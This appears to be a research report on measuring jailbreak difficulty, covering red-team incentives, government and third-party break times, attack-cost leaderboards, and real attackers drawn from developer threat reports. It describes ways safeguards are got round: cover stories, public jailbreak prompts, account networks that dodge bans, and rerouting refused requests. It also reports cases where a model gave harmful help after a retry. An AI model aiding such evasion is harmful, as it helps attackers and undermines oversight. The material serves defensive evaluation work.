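| Level of detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
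| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The researchers controlled how detailed the instructions were, so this is the strongest evidence of cause and effect. But the effect is small and depends on the type of harm. Success fell as the instructions became more specific for physical harm and loss of autonomy, but was highest with the most specific instructions for psychological harm.

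A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean better attacks, because broad instructions may produce more successes but less serious ones. An attacker told to find any physical harm can make a mild request that the model will probably fulfil, which isn't an option for an attacker told to pursue a particular deadly weapon. A developer who cares about a specific danger should name it in the instructions, even if the success rate drops.

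The results for length, examples and definitions are much weaker evidence. The researchers compared instructions that already had these features with instructions that didn't, rather than adding or removing the features themselves, and there were only five originals. The seven-percentage-point difference for examples comes from comparing two of the originals with the other three, which also differed in tone, rules and purpose. Any of these could explain the difference.

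The main patterns held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as the target. But people may respond differently. A person might copy an example and stop looking elsewhere, so examples could lead to more successes but less varied ones. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations can't replace research with human participants.

The experiment didn't vary incentives because its attacker was a program. No published study seems to have randomly assigned pay, time or rewards to people who red-team AI. All the evidence about human incentives comes from software bounties or from comparing red-teaming exercises that also differed in other ways.

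Such a study would be fairly easy to add to an existing test. OpenAI's workers attempted 265 tasks against the retrained model. Suppose OpenAI had offered the pot on a random half of those tasks and only base pay on the rest. If the pot doubled the success rate from 12% to 24%, the comparison would have had roughly a three in four chance of detecting the difference, assuming the tasks were independent. Detecting smaller effects would require more workers.

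### Exposure to harmful material

Successful red-teamers spend their day reading the material that a safeguard is meant to block. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares them with content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social networks. Repeated exposure to traumatic material at work is one of the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, and several moderators have sued their employers. Red-teamers also have to produce the material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this creates separate risks, because testers play roles and develop the harmful content with the model. After each attempt, they have to record how bad the content was and then start again.

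In the 2022 exercise reported by Ganguli and colleagues, Anthropic warned workers about what they might see, encouraged breaks and let them avoid any topic they found upsetting. Professionals who had managed similar work advised paying workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress. Anthropic followed this advice for the people who reviewed finished conversations, paying them at least $20 an hour.

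The reviewers seemed to cope well. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated feeling upset at 0.31 on average and feeling attentive at 1.73. But these figures come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the work unbearable had probably left or declined to answer. The ratings also cover only people who read attacks, so they don't show how the people who wrote them felt.

Letting testers avoid upsetting topics is humane, but it can leave those topics undertested. In the sample of 1,000 attacks, child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common subjects. If few testers try a subject, a low number of failures is weak evidence of how the model would handle it. A developer who needs those subjects covered has to hire people who agree to work on them, and support them properly.

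Paying testers for successful attacks makes it harder for them to stop when they are distressed, since they may lose the bounty. Fatigue also makes hours a poor measure of effort. The last hour of an eight-hour day of testing may be far less productive than the first, but both count equally in the total.

Automating the attacks reduces red-teamers' exposure to disturbing material but doesn't end it. Feffer's team used a program to write its attacks and still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when checking the results.

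### When the developer is the employer

A developer that hires testers decides whom to recruit, how long they work, what they attack and whether anyone outside sees the results. It has good reason to want serious flaws found before release, when it can still fix them, but less reason to publish them. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that most organisations that do red teaming have strong incentives to keep their findings private, partly because the results can be embarrassing.

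A developer can get a reassuring figure by hiring beginners, giving them an afternoon, and paying them the same whether or not they succeed. It can then truthfully report that nobody broke the safeguard.

Developers can prevent some of this. Anthropic assigned its crowdworkers at random and concealed which model they were attacking, so it couldn't favour a model by giving it weaker testers. OpenAI's tasks had success criteria that code could check, which left little room for generous marking. These precautions make a comparison between two systems fairer, but the developer still chooses how much effort goes into attacking them.

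An outside red-teaming company wants to be hired again, so it may hesitate to embarrass a client, though a company that never finds anything will also struggle to win work. Scale AI benefits commercially from evidence that human testers find problems that programs miss. However, Li and colleagues caution against concluding that human red teaming is superior, and they released many of the successful attacks for others to examine.

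Testers paid for each successful attack earn more when borderline answers count as breaks, which biases them in the opposite direction from a developer who wants a clean result. A third party should therefore judge disputed cases. An evaluator who can publish without the developer's approval is even more independent, but usually depends on the developer for access to the next model.

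## How long government and outside experts take to break safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with roughly 100 staff, tests leading models in cooperation with their developers. It measures the strength of a safeguard by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, counts a jailbreak as successful only if it produces forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In Anthropic's bounties, Cunningham and colleagues required only half of an unguarded model's score. An attacker whose answers reached 60% of that score would have succeeded in the bounties but not in the institute's test, so the hours taken to break safeguards in the two aren't comparable.

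By the time of the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute's best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on the first system and over seven hours on the second. The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

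The expert found and applied a public attack on the first system but had to develop a new one for the second. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time originally spent discovering the public attack. If the expert had needed two hours to invent an attack on the first system, the ratio would have been 3.5 instead of 42. The gap could also disappear if someone publishes the jailbreak for the second system and the developer doesn't fix it, since the next attacker may then need only 10 minutes there too.

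The comparison still shows some progress, because a system that can be broken with a public attack is worse defended than one that requires an expert to invent a new attack. But one break on each system is very little data. If breaks come at a constant rate, times of 10 minutes and seven hours are compatible with a true ratio of average break times anywhere from 1.1 to about 1,600, at the 95% confidence level. This is barely enough to show that the second system was harder to break, and almost useless for estimating how much harder. The experts also had six more months of practice by the second test, which would make the measured ratio too low.

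The press release says the change happened "between model generations", but the institute doesn't name the systems or say whether the same developer made them. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended domains, so the figure doesn't represent safeguards in general. Speaking as head of the institute's red team in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies called hours "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

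### Developers, requests and open weights

Davies gave approximate times for two other comparisons.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

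The gap between types of request on a single model is almost as large as the gap between the two systems in the headline comparison. A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards while users are posting harmful replies from the same model. The company may be describing its defences against biological misuse, while the users have asked for something it guards against much less.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to protect. A user can easily remove the model's training to refuse and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have. The UK AI Security Institute found that experts broke these models very quickly, in about the same time as the less well-defended closed models. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, the institute reported that this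 worked for open models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

The institute found only a weak tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, with how well they resisted attacks from the agent contest it had run with Gray Swan. Exam scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of 0.31). The contest measured how often attacks on agents succeeded, so the result may not apply to the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak.

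Panfilov and colleagues found that the same automated attacker did worse against more capable targets. The two findings are compatible because people can adapt in ways the automated attackers didn't, and developers differ in how much safety work they do on equally capable models.

The institute thinks the differences come mainly from how much effort developers put into building and testing defences. Its best evidence is the difference between requests on a single model, since the model's capability is the same. Effort may not fully explain even that difference. The institute notes that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because the developer can block more of it without annoying ordinary users. The institute also doesn't publish what developers spent, so outsiders can't check whether the companies that spent most had the safeguards that were hardest to break.

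### Results from 2026

In spring 2026, the institute's experts took about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to comply with cyberattack requests. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported the jailbreak in May. It worked on every malicious request in the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI supplied the requests. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

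The seven hours in the earlier comparison were for biology, so the slightly shorter time of six hours doesn't mean that safeguards got worse. Six hours is better compared with the 10 minutes that Davies gave for harmful requests outside biology. The difference suggests that OpenAI had started to defend cybersecurity seriously, though Davies was describing a different model and a mixture of subjects.

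The institute's US counterpart, CAISI, doesn't seem to have published any figures on how long safeguards take to break. The two bodies jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026, but they examined its ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than its safeguards.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures robustness in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested models with static attacks built from 67 known components, mostly from public sources. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as biology or cybersecurity. The dollar figures are estimates for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and chooses combinations at random.

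| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random choices | In 500 expert choices | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

These results support the institute's finding that developers differ widely, and show that a single company's progress can be uneven. The expert's choices included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more. Safeguard work aimed specifically at biology would produce this pattern.

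The $14,000 figure is not the price of breaking the two strongest models, because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. They say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. None of their 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, including cybersecurity, yet the institute's experts had earlier broken it in six hours. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the months between the two tests. If it didn't, the large static test missed a weakness that experts who could adapt their attacks had found.

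Staff at the institute below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times. At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about £85 an hour, so six hours of an expert's time costs roughly £500. This estimate leaves out computing costs and the years spent learning the skill, but it shows how much the cost of breaking a safeguard depends on who is attacking.

Nobody seems to have published how long experts take to break the newest models' safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers these models but reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the figure for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 12 attempts on the first and 50 on the second for an even chance of at least one success. That success might give the attacker only one answer, whereas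 the institute's experts look for a method that gives nearly all the answers.

### What the hours leave out

To prevent misuse, the institute withholds details of how it runs its most sensitive tests, so readers don't know how many people worked on each system. When reporters visited in May 2026, four experts were attacking one chatbot. It is unclear whether the published figures are elapsed hours or total hours of labour. If four people work together for seven hours, the total is 28 hours of labour.

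The hours for one test don't include the time the testers spent learning which ideas have worked on similar systems, though they have attacked leading models for years. The hours also leave out the time spent writing any software for earlier tests. The testers keep improving too, and Davies said that his team had responded to each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks.

Automation makes expert hours even harder to compare over time, because a test can use very little expert time and an enormous amount of computation. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers also automate the search. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a common AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

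Sharma and colleagues warned that people who track their own hours, as in Anthropic's bounties, may overstate the time they spend.

The institute's access differs from an ordinary user's. Developers sometimes give it a model before release, or with different safeguards from those on the public version. Its researchers don't learn how companies train the models, but they work with the developer's permission and can send thousands of suspicious messages without worrying about losing an account or hearing from the police.

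In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the institute, suggest a way to account for bans. The developer lets testers keep their accounts, but tells them each time they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their hours. The penalty is based on a second team's estimate of how long it takes to get a new account. Suppose a tester needs seven hours to find a jailbreak and would have been banned every half hour, or 14 times. If a new account takes two hours to get, the bans add 28 hours, for a total of 35. A developer with the same classifiers but strict identity checks could be much harder to attack, and the institute's figures wouldn't reflect this.

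Time to first break also doesn't measure how long it takes to find the next one. Two systems might each take an expert seven hours to break, but a second jailbreak might take 10 more minutes on one and 40 more hours on the other. Repairing the first flaw would add hardly any protection to the former and some to the latter. This difference matters in practice because the UK AI Security Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities when it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological safeguards in 2025.

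Clymer and colleagues would instead plot, for each tester, the total number of harmful requests the model has fulfilled after each hour of work. The curve jumps when a tester finds a universal jailbreak and climbs slowly when she has to find a separate way past the safeguard for each request. The developer can use it to see how much harm she could have done by any given hour.

The number of hours it takes to find a jailbreak also doesn't measure how much damage it could do. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity scale much like Anthropic's. A jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find could get a high or low grade on such a scale.

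### From expert hours to novice hours

The institute expects a novice to take "far longer" than seven hours to develop a similar attack. It gives no specific estimate, and there is very little evidence to base one on.

FAR.AI's experiment comes closest to comparing an expert with a novice. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's choices were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of random choices, so the expert was 12 times as successful per choice. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert was 26 times as successful. If the same ratios applied to hours, a novice would need about 85 or 180 hours to do what took the institute seven.

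Neither figure deserves much confidence. The ratio doubled from one model to the other, and it couldn't be calculated for the two strongest models because neither method found anything. The random choices also don't represent a real novice. They came from a program that experts built, using components that experts selected, and a novice would have neither. But a novice can read about what works and learn from failures, which the program couldn't do. The expert was a single person, and had to spread the choices evenly across 23 basic types of attack instead of concentrating on the best.

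A test with unskilled attackers could reveal which of a weak model's defences need the most work, even if it greatly underestimated how fast an expert would get through them. For Grok and Gemini, the subjects on which random attacks did best were almost exactly those on which the expert's attacks did best, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and subject. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

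"Novice" can also mean someone new to the dangerous subject or someone new to jailbreaking. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the subject and less than $30,000 to spend. Such a person might know nothing about biology but have spent years jailbreaking chatbots. The testers in Li and colleagues' experiment on biology questions were similar. For them, the conversion factor for finding a jailbreak could be close to one, although they might struggle to use the answers.

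A single factor would be misleading even for people who are new to both. Suppose one novice in 1,000 could break a safeguard with a month's work and the rest never could. The typical novice's time to break it would be infinite, but if 1,000 novices chosen at random all tried, there would be a 63% chance that at least one could do it. If that person then posted the jailbreak online, everyone else could copy it in minutes, faster than the expert who had to invent one. The factor therefore depends on whether a developer is worried about a lone novice, the first success in a large group, or someone who copies a published jailbreak.

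Clymer and colleagues use experts as a cautious stand-in for novices, which avoids having to convert expert times into novice times. If an expert needs seven hours, they assume a novice would need at least as long. To account for novices copying existing jailbreaks, they would let testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, and would keep testing after release. This is reasonable when the danger is severe, but it can make a safeguard look much weaker against novices than it is. They warn that overly cautious tests could burden companies unnecessarily, and describe their risk calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

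A direct experiment would be better. The institute could ask novices and experts to attack the same safeguard, with harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, and publish the share of each group that had succeeded by each hour. It already recruits novices for other research, including a study in which non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol as a group with only the internet.

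Fifty novices working 20 hours each would work 1,000 hours in total, about a fifth of the estimated total in Anthropic's first bounty. Even if none of them succeeded, the result would put a 95% upper bound on their break rate of one per 333 hours, about 1/48 the rate of an expert who needs seven hours.

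## How much effort real attackers spend

The institute's experts attack AI systems with the developers' permission. Most of what outsiders know about unauthorized attackers comes from developers' threat reports, which describe accounts the developers have banned. These reports usually include the attacker's goal and what happened, but rarely the hours spent or the number of requests the model refused. Readers therefore have to infer the attacker's effort from other signs, such as whether she came back after a ban.

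### Copied prompts and cover stories

In early 2025, government-backed hackers seemed to put very little work into jailbreaks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes the observed attempts as basic and reliant on public prompts. One hacking group tried several public jailbreaks on Google's Gemini to get attack code, according to Fortune (2025). TechTarget reports that such attempts failed and that Google's researchers saw nothing "original or persistent".

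Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that state hackers were still using simple cover stories in May 2026. A North Korean group sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts, but it was analysing known software flaws rather than repeatedly trying to get past a refusal. Persistent use of a model can therefore involve little effort to break its safeguards.

Attackers often need little effort. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Claude refused to write a report for a Chinese local security body on suppressing dissent. The user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target. In another, a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. The studio didn't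 need a jailbreak. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companionship app, and Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange Anthropic sampled.

The attackers in these cases succeeded the easy way, so the cases are little evidence of what they could have done if it had failed.

### Persistent attackers

The same Anthropic report describes people who kept going after the easy way failed.

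| Attacker | Goal | Signs of persistence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons developers in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Hid their purpose in several ways over many sessions | Claude's safeguards blocked many requests but not all. A test rocket apparently failed, and Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Iranian malware developer | Tools for spying on people in Iran | Worked through 16 single-user organisations with free accounts | Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the purpose was less obvious |
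| Operator of a platform reselling AI access to biologists | Help with research that included making a virus more dangerous | Returned within days of a ban, then used new identities | Classifiers blocked the original requests. The operator sent refused requests to other models, and the research continued |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Access to an unreleased Claude model | Tried more than a dozen routes and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days | Stole access keys from an AI vendor but never reached the model |
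| AI lab copying Claude's abilities without permission | Claude's hidden reasoning | Sent more than 12,000 trial requests, each using a different technique | Most failed, and the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign |

The people in the table differ in how much harm they meant to do. Anthropic doesn't claim that the biologists intended any, and the biologists' research could also help develop vaccines. But the platform's operator put work into getting around the classifiers, and wrote a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model.

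Skill and persistence no longer seem to be confined to state attackers. In 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The scores combined the threat each attacker posed, how much the model contributed and the possible damage. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of an attacker's score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

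Persistence also takes less and less human effort, because programs can do more of the work. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to teams of autonomous agents. These agents mostly attack other people's computers, but the lab in the table shows that someone can also automate the search for a way past a model's safeguards. Sending 12,000 trial requests by hand, at one a minute, would take 200 hours.

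### One search, many users

Attackers like that lab barely show up in averages. Suppose 10,000 people try to jailbreak a chatbot. All but one spend five minutes pasting in old prompts, and fail. The last spends 200 hours and finds a universal jailbreak. The average effort is just over six minutes, so a tester who allowed a hundred times the average, about ten hours, would probably stop long before finding it. If the finder posts the jailbreak online and 2,000 people use it successfully, her search comes to six minutes per successful user.

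People who spent five minutes pasting early jailbreak prompts into ChatGPT were often using the product of months of someone else's work. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on sites such as Reddit and Discord between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 131 communities around these prompts, and 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts succeeded in 95% of the researchers' attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for over 240 days.

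The study is old by the standards of the field. Experts now need hours to find jailbreaks for the best-defended subjects, and developers watch public forums, so a posted jailbreak may not last as long. The researchers could also collect only jailbreaks that had been shared in places visible to them. People who sell jailbreaks or keep them for their own use have good reason not to share them there.

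Some groups formally divide the work. In February 2025, Microsoft named four members of a network it calls Storm-2139, which had used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members built the tools, others adapted and sold them, and the network's customers used them to make prohibited images, including many sexual images of celebrities. Customers in such a network mostly just have to pay. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese state security bureau wrote up its method as a manual for using AI, so colleagues could repeat it without working anything out.

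Large organisations can also reuse a discovery themselves. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, and accuses Alibaba of training its own models on Claude's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't say which lab ran the trial of 12,000 requests, but in a campaign of that size the trial would be less than 0.01% of the traffic. Commercial rivals may therefore be among the most determined attackers. Google (2026) said in February that it had seen no direct attacks on leading models by state-type hacking groups, but frequent attempts by private companies to extract a model's abilities.

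A jailbreak that works on several companies' models can spread even further, and a fix by one company leaves the others exposed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK's cybersecurity and AI security agencies have raised as a research question whether developers could handle such attacks jointly.

### Bans and rival models

A real attack is harder than a test in some ways. The attacker faces bans, monitoring and fixes to the weaknesses they exploit, and has no grader like the one in Anthropic's 2025 demo.

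The missing grader matters much more for some harms than for others. Instructions for a chemical weapon are hard to check, but someone who asks for malicious code can run it. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild it until they no longer did. Even the weapons developers in Yemen had a rough test in their launch, and when it failed they went back to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. A contest that gives entrants a grader is therefore more realistic for cyberattacks than for chemical weapons.

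Bans also delay some attackers much less than one might expect. The time penalty that Clymer and colleagues propose for each ban suits an attacker who replaces accounts one at a time, but many attackers have replacements ready. Google has seen hackers linked to China combine accounts from several AI companies and try a script that registers new ones automatically. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set.

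A large set of accounts can also hide how much one attacker is doing. Anthropic says that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many ordinary users send. A developer that looks for individual accounts with unusually heavy traffic would miss this unless it noticed that the accounts were connected.

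Attackers spend money or effort to buy or steal accounts. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that underground prices for AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. The price increase alone doesn't show whether access became harder to get, which would be a good sign for safety, or more valuable to criminals, which would be a bad one.

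An attacker may also decide that breaking a particular safeguard isn't worth the trouble, and use another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more of the people it bans seem to use several models. A safeguard that makes an attacker switch can still reduce harm if the other model is weaker. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and limited in value. The classifiers had limited the help the researcher got, but a test of whether Claude helped at all would not have counted this as a success.

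Attackers switching to another model is more worrying when that model is nearly as good or runs on their own computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system itself runs on local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but couldn't switch off the system.

### Time and money

A test ends on a set date, but a real attacker can return to a problem later, when a new model or jailbreak appears. Not all attackers are that patient. CyberInsider reports that one criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would have more than doubled that time, and the criminal might well have gone elsewhere. The same delay would hardly matter to a state weapons programme.

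Attackers can stand to gain far more than any bounty pays. The Russian-speaking criminal who wanted the unreleased model had earlier tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data from one victim. That is 30 to 50 times the $50,000 OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak in biology. Most of the work was ordinary hacking and the victim may never have paid, so a jailbreak would be worth less than the full sum. But if it raised the chance of such a payment by five percentage points, it would be worth $75,000 to $125,000 to the criminal.

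### The attackers nobody reports

All these cases involve attackers who were caught. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways the company finds them: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. An attacker who evades all four doesn't appear in any report.

Banned accounts can badly underrepresent careful attackers. Suppose a model has 900 careless attackers and 100 careful ones, and the developer catches 90% of the careless attackers and 10% of the careful ones. It bans 810 careless attackers and 10 careful ones. Careful attackers are 10% of all attackers but only about 1% of the banned accounts.

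Attackers who need many attempts are also more likely to be detected. If each harmful request has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering an investigation, someone who succeeds after five requests will almost certainly go unnoticed, while someone who sends 5,000 has a 99% chance of being caught. Threat reports therefore overrepresent attackers who fail repeatedly relative to those who succeed quickly.

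Published cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic says its cases aren't typical misuse, because it picked the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues included only accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the attacker's methods. Google DeepMind (2024) studied nearly 200 media reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024, so it missed anything journalists didn't hear about or didn't find interesting. These sources can show that a kind of attacker exists, but not how common that kind is.

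Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1% between the two halves of their study year. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It could explain the whole rise if, in the second half, Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching the riskier accounts relative to the rest. They also note that more attackers were asking for help inside networks they had already entered, which suggests a real change. But that evidence comes from the same accounts, so changes in detection may have affected it too.

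Reports that nobody has broken through need similar care. Google said in May 2026 that attackers had no breakthrough way past the core security of leading models, but this null result covers only what Google could see. In the operations it disrupted, Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of copying. The models' safeguards may have worked, attackers may have preferred weaker models that were easier to use, or some attackers may have succeeded unnoticed. Providers also can't see what people do with open-weight models they run on their own computers.

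Anthropic's own tools missed at least one operation, a Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic that the company learned of when outside investigators tipped it off. Tips like this could be used to estimate roughly how much a company misses. If outsiders independently uncovered 20 operations on a company's model, and the company had already caught 12 of them, it is probably catching about 60% of the operations that outsiders can find. The figure would be lower for quieter attackers. No AI company seems to have published such a comparison.

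## What level of effort pre-deployment tests should assume

Before release, a developer has to decide how hard to attack its own model without knowing who else will attack it. It can test against the strongest attackers it can assemble or against the attackers it expects. It can also measure how much time or money it takes to break the model, and compare that with what an attacker would gain or with how long the developer would need to notice and repair the damage.

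### The strongest attacker available

Nasr and colleagues take their standard from cryptography. Cryptographers define security against every attacker who stays within some limit on computation, and they assume the attacker knows how the cipher works, so they don't have to guess who will attack or how persistently. Nasr and colleagues apply this standard to language models at three levels of access, in which the attacker sees the model's internal workings, its output with probabilities attached, or only the text. They assume ample computation at every level because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. They would accept a defence that relied on making attacks require too much computation, but only if the amount were beyond current technology, as it is for a good cipher.

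This is a sensible standard for a paper that proposes a new defence, since readers want to know whether the idea works. It also suits open-weight models, which attackers can work on for as long as they like.

Nasr and colleagues use this standard to criticise weak tests of defences and don't propose it as a rule for releasing products. As a release rule, it would fail every system the UK AI Security Institute has tested, because the institute has found a universal jailbreak in each one. A system that takes an expert ten minutes to jailbreak and one that takes seven hours would both fail. A developer who followed the rule strictly would release neither, and would have little reason to improve the first.

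A cryptographer can sometimes reason mathematically about all attackers within a given limit, but a red team consists of particular people using particular programs. In practice, "the strongest attacker" therefore means the strongest one the developer could find and afford, and readers still need to know how strong that attacker was.

### The attackers in the threat model

Companies mostly try to match their tests and safeguards to the people they are worried about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological risk that depend on whom the model could help. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1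 but not CB-2. Although the thresholds are based on what the model can do rather than how well its safeguards hold, they indicate whom a red team should imitate.

Anthropic also varies safeguards by user. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which is more permissive. Vetting reduces the number of people who can attack Mythos, although an attacker could still steal a vetted organisation's account.

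Developers can set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer first measures how much effort testers need to get harmful help. It then estimates how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would persist, and how much the model would raise their chance of success. The developer combines these estimates with the test result to calculate the expected harm, which it compares with a limit. It keeps testing after release and responds if new jailbreaks push the estimate above the limit. A critic can identify an assumption she rejects, change it, and recalculate the expected harm.

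The main objection is that the developer may assume the wrong kind of attacker, and it has an incentive to assume a weak one. Its evidence about past attackers comes mostly from those it caught. A threat model that assumes isolated beginners also leaves out those who copy an expert's jailbreak from a forum.

The attacker a test should assume can also change from one model to the next. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If a model is useful to such people, they have a reason to attack its safeguards, and a test with beginners no longer represents the threat. Clymer and colleagues use experts as stand-ins for beginners, which reduces this problem but makes some safeguards look weaker than they are.

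### Cost, gain and time

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a weakness matters in practice only if the result of exploiting it justifies the cost. Attackers have limited budgets and look for the best return, so a defender should try to make the cheapest attack too expensive for realistic attackers rather than seek perfect robustness.

The least an attacker must spend depends on what they want from the model. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a single model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. If it costs $100 to break the model on an average request but $20 on a request about fraud, a developer who compares fraudsters' gains with the average would overestimate how many of them the cost deters.

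A bigger problem is that attackers share jailbreaks. Suppose one costs $5,000 to find and is worth $50 to each of 1,000 people. Its total value is $50,000, but a finder who wants money will do the work only if she can collect enough to cover her cost. If she can charge each user only $2, she collects $2,000 and loses $3,000. The safeguard deters her, but not someone who would post the jailbreak for free to gain an audience. Comparing cost with value therefore works best for attackers who want profit and keep what they find to themselves.

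A safeguard can also be useful because it delays misuse. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know about or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it in practice. Governments and companies can prepare during this time. The institute expects the cost of building a model with any given capability to keep falling, so strong safeguards on the leading models can delay misuse but can't prevent all of it. Its December 2025 report put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. If an open model will soon offer the same dangerous help, a safeguard that holds for two years may add little to one that holds for eight months.

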